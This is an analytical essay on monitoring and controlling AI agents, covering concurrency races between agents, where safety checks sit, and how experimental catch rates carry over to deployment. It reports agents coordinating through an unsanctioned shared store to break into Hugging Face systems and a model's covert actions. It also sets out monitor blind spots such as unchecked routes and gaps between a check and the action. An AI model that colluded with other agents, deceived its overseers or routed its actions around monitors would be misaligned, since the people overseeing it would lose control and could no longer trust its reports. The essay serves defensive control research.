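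Agent A listed the services before the copy existed. Agent B read the image name 4.5 seconds into the run and created the copy at 6.1 seconds. Agent A then repaired the three services on its list at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the copy still used the bad image and was ready to receive customers' traffic at the next release. The copy appeared in Agent A's final check, but Agent A judged it to be outside its task.

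If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up with the good image. Database researchers would say this run was not serializable, meaning that its result doesn't match the result of running the agents one at a time in either order. Giving each agent its own objects to change wouldn't have helped, because the agents already changed different objects and the error came from what Agent B read. A monitor that checked only Agent B's calls would have received a request to copy the current image, which was what the user had asked for.

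### A limit that two agents share

Actions that are each acceptable alone can also break a rule together. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) gives the example of a hospital that needs at least one doctor on call. Alice and Bob are both on call and ask to be taken off. Two database operations run at the same time, and each confirms that two doctors are on call, then removes one. Because the operations change different rows, the database detects no conflict, and the hospital has nobody on call.

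This pattern is called write skew. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* illustrates it with a bank that lets an account go negative as long as the total of the jointly held accounts doesn't. If a couple has 100 euros in each of two accounts, they can withdraw 150 euros from either one, but withdrawing 150 from each would leave them 100 euros in debt.

Zhou and Zhang illustrate the same difficulty with a purchasing example. A user allows an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each of which may buy one. Each buys an item and stays within its own limit, but the user gets two items. If each purchasing agent has a monitor that checks only that agent's limit, all four conditions can hold. The containment formula still fails, because the controls allow two purchases and the user's policy permits only one.

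A common count isn't enough unless the system updates it at the right moment:

| Design | Agent A's check | Agent B's check | Items bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate allowances | One left in its own allowance | One left in its own allowance | 2 |
| Common count, reduced after the purchase | One left | One left | 2 |
| Common count, checked and reserved in one step | One left, which it reserves | None left | 1 |

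The second row assumes that both agents check before either has bought anything. The third row is the repair Zhou and Zhang recommend. Let *L* be the limit, *b* the number of items bought and *r* the number reserved. A request for *q* more items succeeds only if

*b* + *r* + *q* ≤ *L*.

The system has to test this and add *q* to *r* in one indivisible step. After Agent A has reserved the item, Agent B's request gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the system refuses the request because the limit is 1. When the shop confirms Agent A's order, the system moves the item from *r* to *b*.

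Developers can't assume that a database will do this for them. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a distributed database from Amazon whose only isolation level permits write skew, in which concurrent operations that are each valid alone jointly break a rule. Customers get around this by designing tables so that such operations must change the same record. For example, two agents that each add a row to a list of orders at the same time could both succeed, but if they instead tried to reduce the same count, their changes would conflict and one would fail.

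A reservation can also help when duplicate detection doesn't. If Agent A's order times out and the agent makes a new plan, such as ordering from another shop, the fixed identifier no longer matches.

If the system keeps the first reservation until the first order's outcome is known, *r* is still 1, and the system refuses the new order. This works only if the system treats the new plan as a new request, because a harness that let Agent A try again under its old reservation would allow both orders. Every way of buying must also use the same count. If the first order did fail, the agent can't buy anything until the shop confirms the failure.

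### Whose action it was

In the template example, a log of the web server's folder would show that the first agent's build published the faulty pages. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that logs often record which agent carried out an action but not what led to it, such as which agent delegated the task. Here, even a complete record of the steps from the first agent's request to the website would omit the second agent's edit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes outcomes that result from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. One can attribute such outcomes only to the participating agents as a group.

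It still helps if the system records which call wrote each version of a file and which versions each process read. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends similar records for agents' stored memories, including their source, time of writing, updates and later uses. With the file records, an investigator could trace the missing notice from the website to the build, and from there to both the command and the template edit. The trace would also include everyone who had ever edited one of the pages, but comparing the versions the build used with those the monitor read would narrow the search to a single edit.

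It is harder to decide which monitor should have caught the problem. The first never received the new template, and the second didn't know about the pending build. An evaluator who scores each monitor on its own transcript would count two reasonable approvals and no misses, although the website is wrong. Counting one miss for the whole system makes more sense. When agents share a credential, it is also hard to tell which one acted, because the service's log shows the same account for all of them.

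### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes to keep them apart, but they could all reach an internal store of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this store as an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. An agent's actions in its own sandbox could therefore depend on what another agent had written.

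METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sampled 100 messages and searched about 1,300 agent transcripts for the actions that wrote and read them. It concluded that the agents in these transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they contained only a bit over 90 per cent of the activity. They also lacked times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them. METR cautions that AI agents did much of the analysis and made errors.

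According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), many test runs used the same credential for the package store. After an earlier compromise of the store, OpenAI removed the credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July. The board that METR studied began on 8 July, so this change didn't isolate the agents. Incident response leaders had not yet recognised that the agents were communicating or how much it mattered. Evidence was also split between companies. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that Hugging Face was reconstructing the intrusion while OpenAI separately found unusual activity in the evaluation behind it.

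OpenAI had left out the tool-call review it offers in its coding product, so the incident doesn't show how a blocking monitor would have performed. OpenAI later ran that review on records of the incident and found, in preliminary tests, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A separate monitor for each agent might therefore have prevented much of the harm. The tests don't show whether it would have recognised that one agent's message was influencing another.

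OpenAI has since removed the package store from that environment. It is also isolating other supporting services, setting the same minimum level of monitoring across its research systems, and defining when staff must escalate unauthorised coordination between agents.

Some designs explicitly exclude problems with shared state. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) places a monitor in an operating system's kernel to check agents' calls to outside tools, and counts how many routes to the system the monitor covers. Its scope excludes cases where the target of a call's arguments changes between the check and the use, such as a file path that leads somewhere else by the time the tool follows it. Son considers this gap closed when an agent runs in a single thread, but open under concurrent execution. The scope also excludes collusion between agents through shared memory, because the monitor checks each call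 but doesn't inspect the data that agents exchange. Both gaps can remain even when the monitor covers many routes.

### Separate copies and fixed versions

One remedy is to give each agent its own copy of the project. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents scored 63.3 per cent when each had its own copy and the system validated their work before merging it. Agents without this isolation scored 55.5 per cent, slightly below a single agent's 57.2 per cent. In the template example, the unfinished edit would have stayed in the second agent's copy.

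The copies must eventually be merged, and ordinary merge tools compare only lines of text. They would accept both the call to `f_A` and the renamed function, because the changes are in different files. The monitor therefore needs to judge the merged result. Lyu and colleagues note that much live state, such as a production database or a running cluster, can't be copied this way. Copying a spending limit would recreate the purchase problem, since each copy would allow one item.

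A snapshot, a frozen copy of the inputs at one moment, also solves the problem in the template example. The harness takes the snapshot before the monitor starts reading and then runs the build from it. The published site may be a few seconds out of date, which rarely matters unless someone has just removed a serious error. Snapshots don't protect shared limits, however. Both operations in the hospital example worked from snapshots, so each found two doctors on call.

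The agents can also keep working on live files if the system tracks versions. In *S-Bus* (2026), an agent submitting a change states which version it expects to change, so the system can detect whether another agent has already changed it. Without such a check, two agents may edit different functions in the same file, and the second save erases the first agent's work. For the documentation build, the harness would check the template's version just before publication and return to the monitor if it had changed.

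How often this forces a new review depends on how long a review takes. If relevant edits arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, the chance of at least one during a review of *w* minutes is

1 − e^(−λ*w*).

If edits arrive at random, averaging one every ten minutes, the chance of at least one arriving during a review is under 1 per cent for a four-second review and 63 per cent for a ten-minute one. A person reviewing a busy project might have to start again more than half the time.

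The comparison also has to happen in the same step as the change. Jiang and colleagues check a web page immediately before the agent acts on it, which shortens the gap between check and action from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second. They can't eliminate the gap, because a browser offers no standard way to freeze a page.

Locks avoid the repeated reviews by making other agents wait. Lyu and colleagues compared several methods on ten workloads designed to produce conflicts. Without coordination, only 13 per cent of trials ended correctly. With locks, agents deadlocked, each waiting for another, 0.81 times per trial, and the work went only 1.04 times as fast as running the agents in turn. Restarting an agent whenever its information went out of date was slower than running the agents in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

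Lyu and colleagues' own system instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides whether to revise its plan. This was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn, with correctness within 5 per cent. But the system's guarantee depends on the agents judging these notices correctly, and operators can't rely on an untrusted model to do that. The system also undoes changes that took effect in the wrong order, but this may be too late if someone outside the system has already acted on them.

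### One monitor for several agents

A monitor that received both agents' proposals could have held the template edit until the build finished and detected two orders for the same item. To do this, it would need every agent's pending and running actions, in the right order, and the state they depend on. It would still miss a colleague's edits unless something reported them, so version checks remain useful.

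The main difficulty is volume. METR estimates that it spent about $400,000 in API credits analysing the incident's records over six days. Routine monitoring would involve fewer questions about each transcript, but the agents would have to wait for the answers. A monitor that takes four seconds per review and handles one proposal at a time can make at most 15 decisions a minute across all agents. If it handles several at once, it may again approve two proposals based on the same outdated state.

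Ordinary code can do part of this work quickly by comparing versions and keeping reservations, and a language model can judge the combinations that remain. The code can refuse a second purchase without any information about the item, but it can't detect that publishing the site between two template edits will leave readers without the version notice.

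## Checking effects instead of tool calls

Version checks, reservations and a monitor's verdicts only help if every change has to pass through the code that applies them, so it matters where the check takes place. Most systems check tool calls. Designers can also check effects at a gate outside the agent framework, at the system calls that programs make, or at the edge of the network.

### Four places for a check

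Suppose the agent publishes the installation guide with `make docs` and then emails customers a link to it. A check receives different information about these two actions in each place:

| Place | What the check receives | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The command `make docs`; the email's recipients and text | The whole call, before it starts | What the build's programs do once they are running |
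| External gate | A request to publish and a request to send, each with an identifier | Any effect submitted to it, including late and repeated ones | Whatever the request leaves out |
| System call | Thousands of file accesses, program starts and connections | One access, while the rest of the command continues | The purpose of the access, and often the content |
| Network boundary | A connection to the mail server | Traffic that leaves the machine | Local changes, including publication if the web server reads a local folder |

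*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this mismatch a semantic gap, in which people express a policy at one level but the system can only enforce it at another. Ordinary computers handle the gap by enforcing policies at different layers. For example, the operating system can restrict which folders a browser writes to, while the browser controls which cookies go to which website. Agents turn a broad instruction into low-level actions without such layers in between.

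### A firewall for tool calls

The tool call is an attractive place for a check because the user's request, the agent's identity and the proposed action are all available there. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) argues for deciding whether to allow each tool call separately instead of giving the agent broad permission at the start.

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, present a firewall that does this. Aegis works in four steps:

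1. Its client software modifies the libraries that connect the agent to its model. When a response contains a tool call, the client holds the call and sends its name and arguments to a gateway.
2. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep.
3. It compares the text with 22 patterns associated with known attacks and other risks.
4. It applies the operator's rules, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person.

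While a person decides, the agent runs no tools and sends no further requests to the model. This is the full pause that Khan found missing in other frameworks, although the tests of Aegis didn't include parallel calls.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set its developers built. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent), all ordinary database queries that matched one pattern. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond.

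The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, a firewall that misses 6 per cent of all attacks would still block all 48 about one time in twenty. The sample wasn't random, because the developers drew the attacks from the same documented techniques that the patterns are designed to recognise. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss new variants.

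Aegis offers no protection when an action bypasses its software, for example when a program contacts a service directly instead of through the modified libraries. It also can't check the programs that `make docs` starts. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that application logs may not record what such programs do either.

A rule can also apply to one tool but not to another that does the same thing. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that access checks belonged to individual tools, so a rule in the file-editing tool didn't cover the same edit made through the shell. Stopping a task had a similar weakness. The task's ID referred to a wrapper around the process, so the agent could report that the task had stopped while the process kept running.

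Checking calls one at a time also misses their combined effect. For example, a Microsoft toolkit applies fixed rules to every tool call, but as of April 2026 it couldn't yet recognise a harmful sequence of calls that were each allowed.

### How SoundGate decides

Khan's SoundGate does keep a record across calls, in a separate program outside the agent framework. Before a tool performs an effect, it submits a request that identifies the run and the effect and states whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then goes through these steps in order:

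1. If the operator has stopped the run, it refuses the request.
2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses the request as a duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected this effect, it refuses it again.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds it.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect, and the tool may proceed.

The gate holds each effect until someone approves or rejects it. Approval lets the effect execute once, unless someone has stopped the run in the meantime, and rejection cancels it permanently. If someone stops the run, the gate discards every effect it is holding for that run and refuses new ones.

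In the earlier case, the agent proposes publishing the guide and sending the email in parallel. If the company requires separate approval for each, a reviewer who rejects the guide can also reject the email. The framework still runs the two branches at the same time, but neither can take effect without approval.

After a stop, a blocking tool may keep computing, but the gate refuses the effect when the tool submits it. The gate can't recall an effect it has already released, such as a payment request on its way to the bank. Khan also specifies that a tool must not act when the gate is unavailable, so a crashed gate stops the agent's work instead of letting it through unchecked.

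The gate has an identifier for the email, but a person or another monitor must read the text and judge whether sending it is wise. This keeps the gate's code small enough to verify. Khan proved the four behaviours for a mathematical model of the gate, then compared the model with the actual program over 12 million random operations and found no differences. Earlier rounds of this work had exposed two errors. One allowed a tool to get a held effect released by resubmitting it without the approval flag, and a later approval then released it again.

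None of the violations from Khan's framework tests recurred with SoundGate in place. When Khan repeated the model-driven runs with the gate, no action took effect during the pause. To check whether the gate disrupts legitimate work, Khan ran twenty shop tasks from τ-bench and approved every change immediately. The gate released all twenty changes the agent submitted, with a median delay of about 1.1 milliseconds. This delay doesn't include review time, and a real reviewer would take much longer.

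### Making sure that effects reach the gate

SoundGate's guarantees hold only if every effect is submitted to it. The wrapper that submits a tool's effects takes only 22 lines of Python, but a developer may forget to add it. Khan provides a program that searches the code for such omissions, though it can't find every indirect call.

The Linux kernel can enforce the condition for network traffic. The developer can run the agent's tools in a network namespace, a separate network environment where the gate is the only reachable destination, or attach small programs to the tools' control group to make the kernel refuse any connection that doesn't go to the gate. Either way, an unwrapped email tool fails with an error the first time someone uses it, so the developer learns of the mistake before any email goes out.

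A tool confined in this way can't contact the mail server even after the gate has approved the email, so a component outside the confined environment has to send it. The framework tests that Khan ran under this confinement needed no outside services, so they don't show how well that arrangement works.

Neither network method covers shared files, messages between processes on the same machine, or shared memory. Shared files matter most for the documentation site, because `make docs` publishes by moving files into the web server's folder. This requires no network connection, so the build could publish without going through the gate.

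Two other kernel features, seccomp and Landlock, can close these channels. Seccomp restricts which system calls a process may make. In Khan's test, it blocked all three channels for an unwrapped tool that could otherwise use them. But it also blocked every file write, which would make a build impossible. Landlock can limit writes to particular folders. The build could then write to its private folder but would need another component to publish the pages. Both features are specific to Linux, and Khan didn't test equivalents on other systems.

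### Judging system calls one by one

SoundGate uses the kernel to force effects towards a gate, whereas *AgentBouncer* uses it to examine what a tool does as it runs. When a tool call begins, the harness passes on the user's task, the call and the agent's stated reason for making it. The tool then starts, and each relevant system call goes through the following process:

1. The kernel holds the call before carrying it out. This applies to calls that involve files, starting programs, network connections and managing processes.
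2. The system turns the call into an access request with an operation, a resource and, for files, a mode (read or write). One such request might be to open `install.html` for writing.
3. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in its cache.
4. If there is none, it consults 60 preset rules, which allow common accesses such as loading standard program libraries.
5. If no rule applies, it looks for an earlier approval that covers the whole folder.
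6. If that fails too, a language model acts as arbiter and allows or denies the request.

The arbiter considers whether an access is safe and whether the task requires it. It denies anything unsafe, however useful, and allows anything that is both safe and clearly necessary. In other cases, the less necessary the access appears, the more certain the arbiter has to be that it is safe.

After a denial, the tool receives an ordinary permission error, and the agent gets a summary of what the arbiter denied.

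The kernel can't read encrypted network requests, so it allows outside connections only through a proxy, a program that relays traffic. The proxy decrypts web requests so that the arbiter can read their full address, type and content. For other traffic, the arbiter gets only the destination.

Every request on the monitored list gets a check, but preset rules and caches decide nearly all of them. An average task without an attack produced 28,167 decisions. The preset rules made 96.69 per cent of these and the caches 3.28 per cent. The arbiter, a language model, made only 7.8, or about one in 3,600. If it had judged every request, it would have needed about 25.5 hours and $13 per task.

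### Results against other defences

The developers tested the system on 340 attacks. They combined 85 harmful goals with real software repair tasks and introduced each goal in four ways: through the task description, a tool, a script already on the machine, or the project's own code. The agent was mini-swe-agent. The attacks succeeded 99.41 per cent of the time without supervision and 10.59 per cent of the time (36 of 340) with *AgentBouncer*.

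To measure the effect on ordinary work, they also ran the 85 tasks without attacks. The supervised agent solved 72.94 per cent and the unsupervised agent 71.47 per cent. The gap is about one task, which suggests that supervision did no harm but is too small to show that it helped. The arbiter or rules wrongly denied at least one access in 3.42 per cent of harmless tool calls, but most tools handled the error, so only 0.25 per cent of calls failed.

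Supervision added an average of 47 seconds and a negligible $0.0036 per task. The delay is substantial because an unsupervised task took only about a minute. A developer waiting for the result would notice it more than one who had left the agent to work overnight.

The comparison with other defences shows how much depends on where and when the check happens:

| Defence | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack |
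|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The initial prompt, using a safety classifier | 84.12% | 75.29% |
| Drift | Each tool call, against a plan | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| AgentSpec | Each tool call, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Each tool call, using a safety classifier | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 76.47% |
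| *AgentBouncer* | System calls, before they happen | 10.59% | 72.94% |

A check that can't distinguish harmful calls from harmless ones has to allow both or block both. Drift missed every attack that came through a tool or the project's own code, because the tool call looked normal and the harm happened in the code it ran. LlamaGuard-Tool was nearly as secure as *AgentBouncer*, but only because it refused most calls, which left the agent unable to work.

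AgentSentinel observes events beneath the tool call, but it responds only after an event has happened, by ending the process. In 24 attacks, the full harm had occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process, and in another 37, part of it had. These 61 cases are examples of what can go wrong when the order condition fails, since the monitor detected the problem each time but acted too late to fully prevent the harm.

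The figures come from the system's own developers, who also built the attack set and adapted several of the competing defences to an agent that uses a shell. They tested only one agent. When a different language model served as both agent and arbiter, 7.65 per cent of attacks succeeded.

### What a system call leaves out

Most of the 36 successful attacks involved an access that didn't look harmful by itself, such as reading a file that might be sensitive without doing anything with the contents. Some of these might not count as harm under a different definition. Other attacks succeeded because the arbiter didn't have enough information. In one group of 20 attacks, five succeeded when the arbiter received the name of a settings file that a tool was trying to change but not the new text.

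Ordinary work has the same problem. A build makes an identical request to write to `install.html` whether the guide it publishes is finished or half-finished.

Stricter rules wouldn't solve this. When the developers removed the arbiter and denied everything the preset rules didn't allow, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 8.24 per cent of its tasks because it couldn't save changes to the project. The developers suggest showing the arbiter the content of each write instead.

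### When a process outlives its tool call

*AgentBouncer* wasn't tested on processes that outlive their tool calls, but its design suggests that it would let the file watcher from the documentation example publish the half-finished guide. The arbiter would allow the first build to write to `install.html` at 10:30 and store that decision for the rest of the run. The watcher's request at 10:41 would match the stored decision and go through without a new judgement. Coverage and order would hold, but fidelity would fail, as it did when the check was on the tool call.

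If the watcher makes a request that isn't in the cache, the arbiter may lack the right context. The system discards its information about a tool call when the call returns, and the watcher's request could arrive after that, while the agent is using an unrelated tool. Such confusion occurred in AgentSentinel's tests, where 29 of the 36 false alarms without an attack came mostly from judging an event against an outdated tool call.

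The system waits for running tools before it shuts down, but it is also unclear whether it would wait for a watcher whose call has returned. The developers acknowledge a related limit, that a change may look safe during the run and cause harm only when a later automated job executes it. The nightly publishing job is a benign example of such delayed work, since cron starts it after the agent and its monitor have exited.

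### A model that is not malicious

*AgentBouncer* assumes that the agent's model may make mistakes or follow instructions that someone else has planted, but isn't deliberately working against its operators. AI control starts from the possibility that it is, so the 10.59 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a subversive model would succeed.

The difference affects the evidence in two ways. The developers fixed the attacks in advance, whereas a red team in a control experiment can adapt its actions to the defence. The arbiter also relies partly on the agent's explanation of each call, which is useful context if the agent is honest but doubtful evidence if it is untrusted. Li and colleagues found a similar dependence in a deployed product, where the agent controlled text given to the model that judged permissions.

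The interception doesn't depend on the model's intentions in the same way. A program needs a system call to open a file whether or not the model behind it is honest. In the tests, the tools also ran in a separate container from the monitor. A control experiment could therefore reuse the interception, but it would have to measure the arbiter's accuracy again with an adversarial model.

The other two systems have similar limits. Yuan and colleagues treat the model as untrusted, but they too tested a fixed list of attacks. Khan assumes an ordinary operator and excludes compromised tools, since such a tool can skip the wrapper instead of submitting its effects. Only kernel enforcement would then stop it.

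### The network boundary

A check at the edge of the network can cover traffic from any tool or process, because the file watcher, a forgotten tool and an approved command all have to use the same exit. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) stresses that this works only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. The paper also considers when a function belongs in the network and when it belongs in the programs at either end. The usual advice is to put it in the programs if they can do the job completely. Here the program is the agent, which can't be relied on to enforce a rule it can ignore.

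What the check can catch depends on what it can read. AgentSentinel's monitor received no web addresses or request content, and it judged the connection safe in 32 of 100 network attacks. *AgentBouncer*, whose proxy supplied both, made this mistake in two. To supply them, the proxy must decrypt the traffic, so it also handles any passwords in it and needs careful protection.

Filtering by destination is simpler but can't distinguish two uses of the same service. A company may let its agents reach the mail server but want them to write only to certain people. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend filtering at two levels, with network rules for destinations and application rules for details such as which accounts an agent may contact. Of the agents they examined, only NemoClaw filtered traffic at the network level, while IronClaw had a list of permitted addresses for its tools.

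Zhou and Zhang also point out that permission to read something doesn't imply permission to send it. An agent may need to read customer records to write a report but not be allowed to share them with an outside service. The network boundary is a good place to restrict what the agent sends, but it can't restrict what the agent reads if the records are on the same machine.

### Combining the checks

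*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes combining a check on meaning with a check on system calls. Before a tool starts, one component examines the agent's intended action, the source of the agent's information and the tool's declared requirements, and lists the accesses to permit. The kernel then enforces this list on the tool and every process it starts.

But a list made before the tool starts can become outdated. If it allows the file watcher to write to the web server's folder, it will allow the half-finished guide as well. The documentation team could avoid this by putting the final check where the effect commits:

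- The kernel allows the agent's processes to write to the project and to a private build folder, but not to the web server's folder.
- A small publishing program outside the agent's container takes a snapshot of the finished pages and submits it to a gate, using the run and a hash of the pages as the identifier.
- A monitor reads the snapshot, and the publishing program copies exactly those pages to the web server if the gate releases them.

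With this arrangement, the watcher can build the half-finished guide at 10:41:30, but the monitor reads the actual pages and can reject them. After the operator presses stop at 10:41:50, the watcher may still finish its last build, but the gate blocks publication because the run has ended, even if nobody has found the watcher. The publishing program still has to attribute each build to the right run. A team restoring an earlier version during the same run also needs a new identifier for it, or the gate will reject it as a duplicate.

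The monitor now has to read every version the watcher produces, which could mean dozens in an afternoon. The design is practical because publishing is a single, well-defined step that one small program can control. By contrast, an agent that administers a company's servers changes accounts, databases, network settings and running services, and each would need its own component to hold the change and show the monitor what the change will do.

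## What a fully checked experiment shows about a deployment

Holding every effect for review is much easier in an experiment than in a company. A test environment may contain one project folder and a simulated mail server, while a company's agents may reach hundreds of services. If a study reports that its monitor stopped 95 per cent of harmful actions, readers still have to work out whether that figure applies outside the experiment.

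The reasoning from experiment to deployment usually goes like this:

1. The monitor stopped 95 per cent of harmful actions in the experiment.
2. In deployment, the model's actions pass the same check before they take effect.
3. The model behaves the same way in both.
4. Therefore, the monitor will stop 95 per cent of harmful actions in deployment.

This kind of reasoning belongs in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A sealed container and a company network are different contexts, and the second and third premises have to connect them.

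### What the experiment measured

The first premise is based on a sample of attempts. If a red team made 200 harmful attempts and the monitor stopped 190, it missed 5 per cent, but the true miss rate for attempts of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 9 per cent. This range assumes that the 200 attempts were independent. If they were twenty variations on each of ten ideas, the range would be wider.

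A monitor's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per task. If a task involves ten harmful actions, any one of which would do the damage, a monitor that stops each with a probability of 95 per cent will let at least one through about 40 per cent of the time. If the damage requires all ten, the monitor needs to stop only one and will almost always succeed. Both calculations assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent, but a monitor that misinterprets the task may make the same mistake on all ten actions.

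The catch rate also depends on the blocking threshold. Many monitors give each action a score, and the system blocks actions that score above a threshold the operators choose. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also interrupts more harmless ones. If developers complain about the interruptions and the company raises the threshold, the 95 per cent catch rate no longer applies, even though the monitor is the same.

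### Whether the check is the same

The second premise requires all four conditions to hold in deployment, and coverage alone can be hard to establish. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that METR estimated only about 75 to 94 per cent of the internal traffic of OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring. The estimate came from a pilot exercise that gave outside researchers deep access to OpenAI's systems, and the width of the range suggests that coverage is hard to measure even with that access.

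A deployment can also check everything, but at a different time from the experiment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a model that reviews OpenAI's internal Codex traffic at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context. By then, the tool calls under review have already run. OpenAI separately requires a reviewer called Auto-Review, which can block actions, for all internal Codex use. A catch rate from an experiment with a blocking monitor might be informative about Auto-Review, but it can't show how much harm the end-of-turn review would prevent.

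### Whether the behaviour is the same

The third premise fails if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models to reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. OpenAI cautions that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have influenced these results.

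Behaviour can also differ simply because a deployed model runs for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff observed failures that hadn't appeared in the existing pre-deployment evaluations, and OpenAI paused access to the model. A model that works for longer has more opportunities to take an unwanted action, so some failures may not occur in a half-hour experiment.

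Control experiments partly avoid this problem because a red team supplies the harmful attempts, so the experiments don't rely on the model's natural behaviour. The experimenters try to make these attempts as hard to catch as they can. The third premise then becomes the claim that attempts in deployment will be no harder for the monitor to recognise than the red team's. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it still depends on the second premise, because the red team tested only the routes it had.

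### What a small gap does to the figure

Suppose the monitor misses 5 per cent of the harmful attempts it receives in time to stop them. Call this share *m*, and let *u* be the share of harmful attempts that take effect outside the check. The total share missed is

*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*.

For 1,000 harmful attempts, this gives:

| Share outside the check | Unchecked | Checked but missed | Total missed |
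|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 6.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 14.5% |

In the last row, unchecked attempts add more than twice as much to the total as the monitor's mistakes do. A monitor that misses only 1 per cent would lower the total from 14.5 to 10.9 per cent. Using the original monitor to check every attempt would lower it to 5 per cent. Unchecked attempts become the larger source of misses once *u* exceeds about 4.8 per cent.

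The formula also shows that a fully checked experiment gives a best case, because gaps in checking can only add to the misses. A poor result is therefore more likely than a good one to hold in deployment. If a monitor misses 40 per cent of harmful attempts when it receives all of them, it will miss at least 40 per cent of similar attempts in a deployment with gaps.

Putting METR's estimate into the formula assumes that harmful attempts are distributed like ordinary traffic, and there is no good reason to expect that. If they were, 6 to 25 per cent of attempts would fall outside the check and, with the invented 5 per cent miss rate, the total would be between 10.7 and about 29 per cent.

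### Why an average gives no bound

The value of *u* depends on which routes the agent uses. Suppose the documentation agent can update the website either by running the publishing command, which waits for a review, or by saving pages to a shared folder that syncs to the web server and isn't connected to the monitor. In March, 2 per cent of the faulty pages go through the folder. In April, reviews are backlogged, and the agent, which has been told to finish promptly, sends 40 per cent of the faulty pages through the folder. The total share missed rises from 6.9 to 43 per cent, although nobody has changed the monitor and the agent isn't trying to avoid it.

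With an untrusted model, operators also can't rule out that it would send every harmful attempt through the folder. More generally, let *qᵣ* be the share of harmful attempts that use route *r*, and *mᵣ* the share that the monitor misses on that route. The average is

Σ *qᵣmᵣ*.

If the model chooses the shares *qᵣ*, the average can rise as high as the largest *mᵣ*, which is 100 per cent for an unchecked route. The 6.9 per cent figure was accurate for March, but April's figure could be higher.

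The unchecked route may not lead to anything important. If the shared folder holds only drafts that nobody else can open, it doesn't matter how often the agent uses it. Operators can check this by looking at what the folder is connected to, without predicting the model's behaviour. The model also may not know which route is unchecked, but that is less reassuring because it is hard to verify and could change during a long run.

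Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations examine both what the agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible. To bound the harm, someone has to list the open routes and what each can reach.

### Counting the paths

*Governed MCP*, in which Son describes a monitor in the operating system's kernel, contains an unusually detailed count. The monitor is a gateway for calls made through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gateway mediated all of 123 paths from an agent to the system. Son withdrew this claim after building a new test program, which found 59 paths:

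| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Need no mediation | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions the system offers to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls available to ordinary programs | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| All | 59 | 43 | 10 | 6 |

The ten paths that need no mediation either only read descriptive information or don't touch any resource the gateway protects. The six open paths reach protected resources through calls that store and fetch data or send and receive messages. Son plans to close these paths in a later version.

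This result can be summarised in at least three ways. Dividing 43 by 59 gives 73 per cent, which counts the ten harmless paths against the gateway. Leaving them out gives 43 of 49, or 88 per cent, which is fairer if one accepts Son's judgement that they are harmless. Whether they are harmless depends on the policy. Under a rule that an agent may not send messages after reading certain information, even a read needs attention. The third summary is that six paths are open.

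Both percentages can improve without any change in safety. Suppose Son added twenty more tools behind the same gateway:

| Summary | Now | With twenty more tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mediated, of all paths | 43 of 59 (73%) | 63 of 79 (80%) |
| Mediated, of paths that need it | 43 of 49 (88%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |
| Open paths | 6 | 6 |

An agent can still use any of the six paths it could use before. For a safety argument, "six open" is therefore the most informative summary, if the evaluator also describes what each path lets an agent do. None of these numbers can replace *u* in the formula, because an agent might do most of its work, or none of it, through a single open path.

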